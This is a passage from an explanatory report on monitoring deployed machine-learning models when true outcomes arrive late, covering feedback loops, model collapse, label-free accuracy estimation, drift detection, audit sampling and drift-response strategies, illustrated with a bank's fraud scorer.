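Vaid and colleagues therefore recommend recording whether a doctor acted on each prediction. They say this would require a hospital to stop using the model immediately until it has software that can keep such records. Giving the model this information as an extra input is easier, but in the simulations the model relied on it too heavily and did worse on new patients.

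### Wrong outputs that become labels

A false warning can also lead to data that appears to confirm it. Adam and colleagues describe a model that wrongly rates an intensive-care patient as terminally ill. Doctors switch the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the death enters the training data as a correct prediction. Adam and colleagues use the term "error amplification" for the decline that results when a model's errors corrupt later labels and each update reinforces those errors. The bank would have the same problem if its investigators confirmed held payments as fraud without phoning the cardholder.

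Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die under normal care. The model flags 80 of them, along with 180 of the 900 who would live. In the worst case, every false alarm leads to a death:

| | Against what would have happened | Against the recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 280 |
| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 100% |
| Share of all predictions that are right | 80% | 98% |

Someone who checked this model with complete, undelayed labels would conclude that it was nearly perfect.

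Adam and colleagues simulated this worst case with intensive-care records, updating the model once a year. With a false-positive rate of 20%, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, because it was flexible enough to learn the corrupted labels. A lower false-positive rate slowed the decline. The threshold with the best initial F1 score had a false-positive rate of 19%, but a stricter threshold with a rate of 9% did better in later years.

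Keeping old data also helped. When the training set included all past data, the frequency of model updates made no significant difference. But with a sliding window that discarded old cases, updating more often did considerably more damage, because the corrupted labels soon made up a larger share of the remaining data.

The corrupted labels were hard to find afterwards. On a set of credit data, none of the three methods tested beat guessing. On the hospital data, the best remedy was to drop every case the previous model had flagged, although this discards many true positives. Another suggestion is to record a clinician's opinion before and after the clinician sees the prediction, but only for a random fraction of patients because it disrupts the work.

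This loop may also occur in real markets. Adam and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis that found that price estimates published by Zillow, a US property website, amplified errors in house prices, particularly when the estimates were too high.

### Model collapse

The feedback loop is most direct when a generative model, which produces text or images, learns from the output of an earlier one. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) showed that repeating this can cause model collapse, a progressive loss of information about the original data.

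Rare content disappears first. Suppose a phrase occurs in one of every 1,000 sentences, and a model that has learned this exact frequency generates 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none contains the phrase is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, a successor trained only on those sentences has no example of the phrase to learn from, and its own successors are unlikely to recover it. Errors in fitting each model add to the loss. *Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes this early stage from late collapse, when the output has little variety left. According to Scimex's *Using AI to train AI could cause them to collapse*, nearly all the language models that Shumailov's team trained this way tended to repeat phrases.

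Classifiers that label data for their successors can lose variety in a similar way. If 60% of ambiguous cases belong to one class, a model that always picks the likelier class will give them all that label. A model that picks labels at random, in proportion to its predicted probabilities, will preserve the 60:40 split. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that models that behave more like this random picker tend to be better calibrated and more stable when their outputs are used as training data.

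Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that most earlier studies had replaced the old data in every generation, whereas real datasets tend to grow. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous training set, the error on held-out text rose with every generation. When they added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the error stayed level or fell.

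They also proved a bound on the error for a series of linear models. In the table, the first model's squared error is 1. If new data replaces the old data at each generation, each generation adds another 1. If the developers keep all the earlier data, the i-th generation adds 1/i², because its new errors affect a shrinking share of the data.

| Training data | Error grows as | After 10 generations | After 100 |
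|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic data only | 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 10 | 100 |
| Synthetic data only, in growing amounts | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data plus all synthetic data | 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The last sum never exceeds 1.65, while the other two grow without limit. In the image experiments, however, the error rose slowly even when all the data was kept, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

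By 2026, both sides agreed that pure replacement leads to collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable for models trained exclusively on synthetic data. Much of the remaining disagreement concerns what counts as collapse. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theory, only an error that grows without limit counts. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) applies a stricter standard, counting any error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would give. In the linear example, the error after ten generations is 1.55, while ten times as much natural data would have cut it to about 0.1. This is clearly collapse by the stricter standard, but not by Gerstgrasser's.

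*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively, while *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Both claims can be true, because a little real data may keep the error from growing forever even if a little synthetic data limits how low it can go.

The usual remedy is to keep human-made data in the training set, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends, but such data are expensive to collect and check. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) warns that the burden is greatest for languages with little written material, where generated text can easily exceed human-written text and the people who collect more human-written text often work unpaid.

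An archive of old data costs less than new labels, but the proof that it bounds the error assumes that the world stays the same. Under concept drift, some old labels become wrong. The bank can't protect its fraud scorer indefinitely with cases from before launch, because those cases contain none of the methods fraudsters have invented since. It has to keep paying investigators to label new payments without seeing the model's score.

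## What can be monitored before the true outcomes are known?

Until the true outcomes arrive, the bank has only the payments and their scores. Label-free monitoring uses these to estimate the model's current performance. Every such estimate assumes something about how the world has changed, because the relationship between payments and outcomes can change without affecting the payments themselves or a frozen model's scores.

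### Average Confidence

The simplest method, Average Confidence, uses mean confidence as the estimate of accuracy:

estimated accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Before the true outcomes are known, a model's accuracy can be estimated by averaging its confidence across its n answers. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that this estimate is unbiased if the model is calibrated on current data. Calibration means that each confidence matches how often such answers are right, so the average confidence matches the expected share of right answers. The variance of the estimate is at most 1/(4n), so it shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate.

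The scores also give a margin of error. If the answers are independent, the variance of the number of right answers is the sum of s(1 − s), where s is each answer's confidence score. Suppose a batch contains 400 answers with confidence 0.95 and 100 with confidence 0.70. The estimated accuracy is 90%. The variance is 400 × 0.0475 + 100 × 0.21 = 40, which gives a standard deviation of 6.3 answers and a 95% interval from about 87.5% to 92.5%. A one-point fall in accuracy would be too small to detect reliably in a batch of this size. To narrow the margin to half a point either way, the bank would need about 12,000 answers.

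### Precision and recall

Overall accuracy says little about a fraud model, because most payments are genuine. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, extend the idea to other measures, including precision and recall (the share of frauds that the model flags). Their method, confidence-based performance estimation, treats each score as the probability of fraud and adds the scores up:

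expected frauds flagged = the sum of the scores of flagged payments

expected frauds missed = the sum of the scores of all other payments

Suppose the bank scores 10,000 risky online purchases and holds those at 0.50 or above:

| Score | Payments | Expected frauds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 200 | 160 | Hold |
| 0.02 | 1,800 | 36 | Let through |
| 0.0005 | 8,000 | 4 | Let through |

Estimated precision is 160/200 = 80%. Estimated recall is 160/(160 + 36 + 4) = 80%. If the scores are calibrated, both estimates are right on average. The next table applies the same calculation after three kinds of shift:

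| What changes | Precision: estimated, true | Recall: estimated, true |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: purchases scored 0.02 double to 3,600 and replace some of the safest | 80%, 80% | 68%, 68% |
| Label shift: there are twice as many frauds, of the same kinds as before | 80%, 89% | 88%, 80% |
| Concept drift: 8% of the purchases scored 0.02 are now fraudulent | 80%, 80% | 80%, 52% |

The method handles the covariate shift correctly because each score still corresponds to the same probability of fraud. Under label shift, every score is too low, so estimated recall rises and estimated precision holds steady, although actual precision has risen and actual recall is unchanged. Under concept drift, the estimates don't change, even though the share of fraud the model misses rises from one in five to nearly half. The method assumes the scores are calibrated, but payments scored at 0.02 now have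 an 8% chance of fraud.

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues advise using confidence-based estimates only where nobody expects concept drift, so a fraud team shouldn't rely on them alone.

### Why old calibration may not last

Even without concept drift, a model that was calibrated at launch can lose its calibration when the mix of cases changes. Suppose it scores two kinds of payment at 0.80, and is right for 90% of one kind and 50% of the other. If the first kind is three times as common, the model is right 80% of the time and the score looks calibrated. If the proportions reverse, it is right only 60% of the time, although neither kind of payment has changed.

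Kivimäki and colleagues produced this failure in simulated data. They trained seven kinds of classifier on points that were mostly easy to classify, then raised the share of hard points from 20% to 60% without changing P(Y|X). The boundary between the two classes was a straight line in one scenario and a circle in the other. They compared Average Confidence with two alternatives.

The simplest version of the first alternative, Difference of Confidences, takes the accuracy measured on old labelled data and adds the change in mean confidence since then. If a model is always five points too confident, the excess cancels out.

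The second, Average Thresholded Confidence, uses old labelled data to set a confidence cut-off. If the model was wrong on 10% of those cases, the cut-off is the confidence level below which 10% of them fell. The estimated error rate for new data is the share of new cases below that cut-off. The method can work even if the confidence values are inaccurate, but only if the link between low confidence and error stays the same.

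The table gives results for the largest shift, in batches of 500, after the researchers recalibrated the scores on data from before the shift. The last three columns are average errors in percentage points.

| Boundary and model | Accuracy before and after | Average Confidence | Difference of Confidences | Thresholded Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, XGBoost (boosted trees) | 91.7%, 88.6% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 6.2 |
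| Line, logistic regression | 91.7%, 88.7% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| Line, nearest neighbours | 91.1%, 87.5% | 2.6 | 2.9 | 13.2 |
| Circle, XGBoost | 92.0%, 87.0% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| Circle, logistic regression | 80.1%, 51.8% | 26.8 | 26.7 | 43.9 |

With XGBoost, Average Confidence was off by about one point, which is what chance alone would produce in a batch of 500, so it did nearly as well as possible. All three methods failed with logistic regression on the circular boundary. Logistic regression could only draw a straight line, so it gave the same score to points inside and outside the circle, and how often predictions with a given score were correct depended on the mix of points.

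For the straight boundary, Thresholded Confidence's estimates were off by more than accuracy actually fell, so assuming no change would have been better. The method counts every case below the cut-off as an error, although the model gets many of them right. Suppose the model is right on 70% of doubtful cases and 95% of the others. If doubtful cases grow from 20% to 40% of the total and half of them fall below the cut-off, the method estimates an accuracy of 80%, but the true figure is 85%.

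These were artificial datasets with two inputs each. The second paper used eight real ones from a benchmark called TableShift, which trains a model on one population and tests it on another. The errors here are averages over 1,000 batches of 500:

| Dataset | Accuracy before and after | Loss in points | Error of the estimate in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments (online tutoring) | 94.2%, 58.6% | 35.6 | 31.6 |
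| College Scorecard | 95.7%, 87.9% | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Hypertension | 67.0%, 60.4% | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Diabetes | 87.7%, 83.3% | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Hospital readmission | 66.6%, 62.5% | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Food stamps | 84.9%, 82.6% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Income | 83.1%, 81.3% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Unemployment | 97.3%, 96.2% | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The paper calls these mean absolute errors, but several are smaller than the error that random sampling alone would cause in single batches of 500. They are probably the errors left after overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, so a single month's estimate could be further off.

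Kivimäki and colleagues conclude that the errors are relatively small in most cases. That is fair for estimating the level of accuracy, but a monitoring team needs to know how much accuracy has fallen. In five of the eight datasets, the error was more than two thirds of the drop in accuracy. For ASSISTments, the estimate must have been too high, at about 90%, because a model's mean confidence in a choice between two answers can't be below 50%. A team monitoring that estimate would have seen a drop of four percentage points instead of 36.

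The estimates were worst where calibration was worst. The correlation between estimation error and calibration error was 0.96 for accuracy across these datasets, and at least 0.98 in the simulations for Average Confidence with recalibrated scores. Anyone who can keep a model calibrated can therefore estimate its accuracy. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, adapting the estimate to the current inputs. The idea is to give old labelled cases more weight if cases like them have become more common. In the example of the two kinds of payment, this would correct the score of 0.80 to 0.60. The method works only for covariate shift, and only if the old data include enough cases of every kind the model now receives.

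*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that confidence-based performance estimates tend to be too high after a shift, because models are often overconfident on unfamiliar data. The paper's alternative measures how far a detector's output probabilities have moved from the share of each class in the training labels. On a public set of radar measurements, it did better than the other label-free methods tested. But because its reference is the old base rate, a fraud model that correctly raised its scores after fraud doubled might appear to have got worse.

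### Following gradual change

Another approach assumes that change is slow. Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, start with labelled data from launch and work forward one period at a time. For the bank, the method would run like this:

1. Match this month's payments with last month's so that the total distance between matched payments is as small as possible. (Mathematicians call this optimal transport.)
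2. Follow the matches back month by month to payments from launch, whose outcomes are known.
3. Use those outcomes as estimated labels for this month's payments.
4. Compare the model's answers with the estimated labels.

The method assumes that similar payments in neighbouring months have similar chances of fraud. If the inputs move by at most ε_i in month i, and the chance of each outcome changes by at most L_i per unit of movement, the error of the estimated loss after t months is at most

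L₁ε₁ + L₂ε₂ + … + L_tε_t

With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.02 every month, the bound grows by one percentage point a month and reaches 12 points after a year. Because the bound grows, the method also includes a measure of uncertainty. A payment's estimated label is uncertain if its matches lead back to both frauds and genuine payments, and the bank can ask an investigator about those payments first.

Koebler and colleagues tested the method on two crescent-shaped groups of points that rotated two degrees at each of 100 steps. Matching the current points directly with the original ones worked at first but failed badly once the groups had turned far enough to occupy each other's old positions. Matching step by step tracked the true accuracy best, while the confidence-based methods missed much of the decline.

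By the end of the rotation, the correct answer for the same position had changed, so the method had tracked a form of concept drift without new labels. This worked because the inputs moved along with the outcomes. If the inputs don't move, the outcomes can't change under the method's assumption, so it will report no change even if there is one. A sudden new fraud technique also breaks the assumption.

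### Alarms based on inputs and scores

Some monitors test only whether the inputs or scores have changed, without estimating accuracy. Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*, compared the distribution of a classifier's confidence at launch with the distribution in later data. To create drift, they trained an image classifier without one of its ten classes and then mixed in pictures of the missing class. In one example, the test detected the change consistently once those pictures made up 7% of the total. The classifier gets every such picture wrong, so at 6%, a model that used to be right 90% of the time would be right about 85% of the time, and the test would usually not raise an alarm.

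Testing the inputs directly can be slow. One common measure of the distance between two sets of cases takes time proportional to the cube of the number of cases. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, a paper from American Express, splits the data into batches and compares the distances between them. For 5,000 cases in 50 batches of 100, each comparison is about 2,500 times faster. The method also avoids the usual need to repeat the whole calculation on many random reshufflings of the data.

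### An experiment with 590,000 card payments

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, combined three such monitors on a public set of 590,540 online card transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent, covering 182 days. Solozobov trained a deliberately simple fraud model on the first 30 days and used the next five 30-day periods as test windows. Two monitors used the population stability index to track the model's scores and inputs, and the third tracked the model's uncertainty.

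A score from 0 to 1 combined the monitors' readings with two other quantities, the share of decisions with known outcomes and the age of the newest labels. Those two made up half the weight. The score was meant to express how far a bank can still trust its evidence about the model.

Solozobov then altered copies of the data in three ways. The first added random noise to three inputs. The second added noise and relabelled some payments. The third left the inputs alone and relabelled more and more frauds as genuine. An alteration counted as detected in a window if the composite score was more than 0.05 lower than in the same window of the unaltered data.

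| Alteration | Windows detected | Composite score in the last window | Model's F1 in the last window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.294 | 0.142 |
| Noise in the inputs (covariate shift) | 5 of 5 | 0.105 | 0.123 |
| Noise and new labels (mixed drift) | 5 of 5 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| New labels only (concept drift and label changes) | 0 of 5 | 0.294 | 0.008 |

The zero in the last row was inevitable because the monitors never use the labels. The perfect detection rates include noise that did no harm. In the first window, the model's F1 was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it. In the last window, the composite score was lowest for the copy whose alteration did the least damage, because that copy had the most noise. A team that used the score to decide which of three models to repair first would have chosen the least damaged one.

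A real bank also has no unaltered copy of its data to compare with. Even without added drift, the composite score fell from 0.751 to 0.294 over the five windows, mostly because the labels became older and scarcer. Solozobov counts this as a correct warning that the evidence is out of date, but the bank can't tell from the drop whether the model has become less accurate.

All the drift was artificial. The experiment removed frauds by relabelling them, whereas fraudsters who learn to evade a model add frauds that look genuine. The model was also weak from the start, with an F1 of only 0.133 on its first 30 days.

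A separate simulation covered blind periods (the time before outcomes arrive) of 30 to 180 days. After 60 days, the composite score was 0.418 without drift, 0.346 with covariate shift and 0.242 with concept drift. These scores follow from decay rates built into the simulator, which, for example, multiplies the freshness of the labels by e^(−0.02) each day, leaving 55% after 30 days. The scores illustrate how a bank might discount old evidence, but they don't measure how fast real evidence loses its value.

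Solozobov also describes PRODEM, a 2025 method for predicting when a fraud model's performance will decline, which its developers tested on Mastercard's private data. A second model learns from past declines to predict monthly drops in performance, using quantities that are visible without labels. The method therefore doesn't have to assume a particular kind of shift, which is attractive for a company with years of records. But if a decline has a new cause, the second model has no earlier example to learn from. Solozobov's main objection is that monthly predictions are too slow for a fraud team's daily or weekly decisions.

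### Comparing models with each other

A team can also run a second model on the same cases and count how often the two disagree, but this count misses errors that both models make. Suppose there are two possible answers, each model is wrong on 10% of cases, and half of each model's errors are shared. The models then disagree on 10% of cases, which happens to match each model's error rate. If both start missing the same new kind of fraud, which makes up 5% of cases, each model's error rate rises to 15%, but they still disagree on 10%.

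Zang and colleagues point out that models sharing training data and design are especially likely to make the same mistakes. A second model with a different design helps, but the team has to train, store and maintain it.

Solozobov rates disagreement between two models as moderately good at detecting concept drift, but the card experiment did not test this. Disagreement can detect concept drift only if the inputs also change, because two frozen models otherwise disagree as often as before. Retraining the second model on recent outcomes makes disagreement more informative, but the team then has to wait for labels.

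A method described as detecting concept drift without labels may still depend on a change in the inputs. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) presents two detectors for models that locate devices or spot faulty radio links. One of them treats the deployed model's most confident answers as true labels, trains a copy of another classifier on them, and signals drift if training goes very differently from before. Both detectors identified drift with F1 scores between 0.80 and 1.00. But the drift consisted of new classes, such as locations the model had never seen, so the inputs had changed too. If the deployed model were confident but wrong about familiar inputs, the detector that trains on its answers would be using wrong labels.

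### Testing for harm over time

Two recent kinds of method aim to reduce the false alarms that come with continuous monitoring.

Sequential harmful shift detection tries to ignore harmless changes. A second model learns from old labelled cases which of the first model's answers are likely to be wrong. The test tracks these predicted errors and raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that they have increased by more than the team will tolerate. A new group of customers whom the first model handles well should cause no alarm. But the second model's predictions also depend only on the inputs, so they become outdated under concept drift, just as the first model's scores do.

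Conformal test martingales limit false alarms by keeping a running score. The test ranks each new case by how unusual it is compared with earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. Suppose the score starts at 1, is multiplied by 1.5 when a case falls in the more unusual half and by 0.5 when it doesn't, and triggers an alarm at 100. Without a change, the score's expected value stays at 1, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of it ever reaching 100 to 1%. If 80% of new cases start to fall in the more unusual half when the score is at 1, it will typically reach 100 after about 25 cases.

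The test has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs, whereas a CUSUM chart will eventually raise one if it runs long enough.

An ordinary test of this kind would also react to a harmless change in the mix of inputs. Weighted conformal test martingales, introduced in 2025, give earlier cases weights that match the current mix. According to Solozobov, they adapt to mild covariate shift and raise an alarm for concept drift or extreme covariate shift. They are guaranteed to limit false alarms, but not to catch every harmful change. If concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged, they can't detect it until the outcomes are known.

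### Which shifts each method can detect

The comparison below draws on the experimental results and on what each method's assumptions imply. Concept drift here means that the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same.

| Method | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept drift | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on inputs or scores | Detects it, harmful or not | Detects it if enough cases change, which is unlikely for rare frauds | Misses it | A harmless change in the mix of cases |
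| Average Confidence and confidence-based estimation | Estimates the loss if calibration lasts | Can report the wrong measure as changed | Misses it | The model becomes less sure but stays as accurate |
| Average Thresholded Confidence | Responds, but can overstate the loss | Reliable only if the link between confidence and error lasts | Misses it | More doubtful cases that the model mostly gets right |
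| Step-by-step matching | Follows gradual change | Can miss part of it, because matched cases keep their old labels | Misses it | A sudden but harmless arrival of new cases |
| Disagreement between models | Detects errors that the models don't share | Responds only if disputed cases become more or less common | Misses it | The second model gets worse and the deployed one doesn't |
| Predicted errors, tested over time | Detects harm if the second model's predictions still hold | Predictions may be biased, as with confidence | Misses it | The second model wrongly expects errors on new cases |
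| Weighted conformal test martingales | Adapt to mild shift and flag extreme shift | May flag it once outcomes are known | Can flag it only once outcomes are known | An extreme but harmless change in the inputs |

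## How can a whole chain be monitored and repaired?

If concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged, only true outcomes reveal it, so the bank has to collect some outcomes deliberately. It also has to know which systems use its fraud scores and how much error each can tolerate, because the scorer's own error rate predicts downstream harm poorly.

### A plan for the fraud scorer

The plan starts with a register of consumers, the systems that read the score. Each entry names the system and its owner, what the system does with the score, and the largest error it can tolerate. Access restrictions like those Sculley and colleagues recommend would keep the register complete.

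Every stored score also needs the scorer's version, the time and an identifier for the payment. The identifier lets the bank join the scorer's log to the logs of the block, the review queue and the credit-limit model. For typed decision models, Brom and Weigang recommend logging the input, question, options, model version and probabilities of every call. Descriptions of a model need dates too. Between 29 September and 20 October 2026, Jev's documentation changed to include a new version and experimental image input, so an undated statement that Jev accepted only text became false.

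The bank can then work backwards from what each consumer can absorb to a tolerance for the scorer. Suppose the scorer starts rating nearly every payment too high:

| Consumer | What it can absorb | Largest error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic block | 400 extra wrong refusals per million payments | 0.002, if 2,000 payments per million should score between 0.89 and 0.90 and are spread evenly |
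| Human review queue | 1,000 extra cases per million payments | 0.004, if 2,500 payments per million should score between 0.49 and 0.50 and are spread evenly |
| Credit-limit model | A 10% rise in a customer's average score | 0.001, for a customer whose payments should average 0.010 |

A local check that allowed an error of 0.01 would be five times too loose for the block and ten times too loose for the credit-limit model.

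Errors this small are easiest to find by replaying fixed test cases. The bank keeps a set of old payments, which need no new labels, and runs them through the whole chain after every change to the scorer, its data feeds or the systems that use its scores. If an ordinary restaurant payment scored 0.010 under version 14 and scores 0.020 under version 15, the bank knows before release that credit limits will change. A replay might also have caught Equifax's faulty code in March 2022, provided the expected answers changed with the date, because a test that always used the same date could have missed a fault that froze the date.

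Some models' outputs vary even when nobody changes the model. When Brom and Weigang asked Jev the same questions three times, it made the same decision on 99.3% of them, but only about 95% of its probabilities stayed within 0.01. A team should run its test set several times before a change to learn how much variation is normal.

Brom and Weigang recommend McNemar's test for comparing accuracy before and after a change. The test uses only the cases whose result changed. Suppose the decisions on 30 of 1,000 test payments go from right to wrong and 12 go from wrong to right. If the two versions were equally accurate, changes in each direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

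A replay can't detect a new fraud technique, because the test payments and their outcomes are old. To detect one, the bank needs an audit sample, a random share of current decisions whose true answers it obtains deliberately.

### What an audit costs

The number of labels depends mainly on how small a loss the bank wants to detect. If p₀ is the normal accuracy and p₁ is the lower accuracy it wants to catch, the audit needs about

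n = (1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real loss.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 70 |
| 85% | about 250 |
| 87% | about 670 |
| 89% | about 5,700 |

If each label takes a ten-minute phone call, 670 labels take 112 hours. A team that collects 25 a week would need about half a year, and the accuracy may have changed again by then.

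A simple random sample also contains few frauds. If two payments in every thousand are fraudulent, 670 random payments will include one or two, far too few to estimate the share of frauds the scorer misses. The bank can instead sample each range of scores separately and weight the results. If it audits 300 of the 3,000 payments in one range, each audited payment counts as ten.

An audit at the scorer doesn't cover what happens afterwards, so each final decision needs its own sample:

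- For blocked payments, an investigator phones the cardholder and asks whether the payment was genuine. This costs less than letting random blocked payments through, although some cardholders can't be reached.
- For payments that an investigator has already judged, a second investigator checks the case without seeing the score or the first answer.
- For credit limits, an analyst picks random customers, corrects the fraud scores behind their limits and recalculates. Whether a customer repays may take years to learn, but the bank can find out within days whether the limit rested on wrong inputs.

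Without the third audit, the bank might never notice the error in frequent travellers' limits.

### Why the review queue is a poor sample

Labels from the review queue don't measure the model's overall accuracy, because the queue contains only cases the model was unsure of. The model can get worse on cases it is confident about without any sign in the queue.

Take the earlier model that gives 80% of its answers with confidence 0.95 and 20% with confidence 0.70. People review only the second group. Concept drift then makes the model less accurate on the first:

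| Out of 10,000 cases | Labels | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that people review | 2,000 | 70% | 70% |
| A 5% audit of the other cases | 400 | 95% | 85% |
| All cases | – | 90% | 82% |

The reviewers' 2,000 labels show no change in accuracy, while the 400 audit labels show a fall of ten points. The reviewers' figure is also a bad estimate of overall accuracy in both periods. The bank can combine the two sets by weighting each label by the inverse of its case's chance of being labeled. Each reviewed case then counts once and each audited case counts 20 times, which gives an overall accuracy of 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 85% = 82%.

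### Checking every day without extra false alarms

A bank that tests a fresh audit sample every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Repeatedly testing a single growing sample also raises the chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated data with a constant mean and recalculated an ordinary lower bound on that mean as the data arrived. The bound was meant to be wrong 10% of the time, but the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

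One remedy is to split the 10% among all the planned tests. This controls false alarms but makes the tests slow to detect a real loss, because it ignores how much data successive tests share. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use bounds that allow for continuous checking from the start:

1. Choose a measure of harm, such as the error rate, and the largest increase ε that is acceptable.
2. From labelled cases at launch, calculate an upper bound U on the original error rate. The chance that the true rate is above U is at most δ₁.
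3. After each new label, calculate a lower bound L on the average error rate since launch. The chance that L is ever above the true average, at any time, is at most δ₂.
4. Raise an alarm when L is greater than U + ε.

If the error rate hasn't risen by more than ε, an alarm can occur only when one of the bounds is wrong. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ₁ + δ₂, however often the bank checks. The method requires no assumptions about the kind of shift, and it works with labels that arrive late or in batches, although this delays the alarm. The labels must represent the cases the bank wants to monitor, so labels from the review queue alone aren't enough.

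Harmless changes rarely set off the alarm. In one test with a tolerance of ten percentage points, Podkopaev and Ramdas gave distorted images to a program that reads handwritten digits. Shifting the digits was the only distortion they show that consistently raised an alarm, although it looks like the mildest one to a person. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them changed the inputs but did less harm.

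The guarantee makes the method less sensitive. In one simulation with 1,000 labels from launch, U was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. The tolerance was five points, so L had to rise about 7.5 points above that measured rate to trigger an alarm.

The method can also be slow to detect a late change, because it tracks the average since launch. If the error rate is 10% for the first 10,000 audited cases and 20% after that, the average reaches 15% only after another 10,000. The bank can start a new test at regular intervals, but each new test adds another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that starts a test at every new label. Its guarantee is weaker because it only limits how soon a false alarm occurs on average. If each test has a false-alarm chance of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ labels, or 1,000 labels for δ = 0.001.

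A second model can make scarce labels go further. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model label the cases that nobody audits, then correct for its mistakes. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error rate = machine-judged error on unaudited cases + (true error − machine-judged error) on audited cases

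Suppose the second model's labels imply an error rate of 12% on the unaudited cases and 10% on the audited cases, but the true rate on the audited cases is 15%. The corrected estimate is 12% + (15% − 10%) = 17%. If the audited cases are a random sample, this correction removes the second model's bias on average, however poor that model is. An accurate second model also makes the estimate less variable, so the alarm goes off sooner.

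Adding machine labels to true ones gave a modest gain in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which used one true label and 15 machine labels at each step. When images became increasingly noisy, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method using true labels alone raised one at about step 800. A method with no true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. When a language model answered questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, and true labels alone led to one at about step 530. These results allowed a total false-alarm chance of 25%, and a bank that wanted a lower chance would wait longer for an alarm.

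### Nine ways to respond to drift

After an alarm, someone still has to decide what to do. In December 2026, Brom and Weigang published a comparison of nine strategies for a typed decision model with a promised accuracy of 95% on the cases it decides alone. The model, Laya, handled requests to a voice assistant, as in their test across languages.

Each simulated stream had 9,000 requests. In 60 streams, requests on new topics began to arrive. In another 60, two pairs of meanings swapped labels, and in a further 60, the language switched from Portuguese to English. These changes occurred between the 3,000th and 5,000th requests. Another 30 streams had no change. People labelled every request that the model passed to them, plus a random 5% of those it decided alone. The researchers checked whether accuracy was below 95% in each window of 500 requests.

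The table shows the share of windows after the change in which the model broke its promise:

| Strategy | What it does | New topics | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Nothing | 94% | 96% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Moves the threshold step by step as errors come in | 94% | 95% |
| Page-Hinkley | Retrains when a running total of audit errors grows too large | 93% | 77% |
| DDM | Retrains when the audited error rate rises well above its lowest level | 91% | 65% |
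| ADWIN | Retrains when older and newer audit results differ too much | 88% | 96% |
| Brom and Weigang's loop | Retrains when the audits make a broken promise almost certain | 86% | 93% |
| Periodic retraining | Retrains every 3,000 requests | 83% | 62% |
| Recalibration | Re-estimates the accuracy at each level of confidence | 57% | 38% |
| Learn then Test in every window | Re-sets the threshold with a statistical bound | 37% | 21% |

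The two strategies that did best never retrained the model. They passed more of its doubtful decisions to people.

Brom and Weigang designed the retraining loop themselves and registered their criteria for success in advance. One criterion was that the loop had to have a lower cost than periodic retraining, the best rival, in at least two of the three kinds of change. Each wrong automatic decision added 10 to the cost and each label added 1. The loop failed this criterion because it had a lower cost only for the switch of language, which barely affected accuracy. It reacted too slowly to the harmful changes because it relied on only about 25 audit labels per window. It typically first retrained 1,924 requests after new topics appeared and 2,792 requests after the labels were swapped. On the streams without a change, the loop never retrained, while periodic retraining did so unnecessarily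 three times.

Re-setting the threshold in every window is expensive in staff time. The error counts in this table follow from the reported costs:

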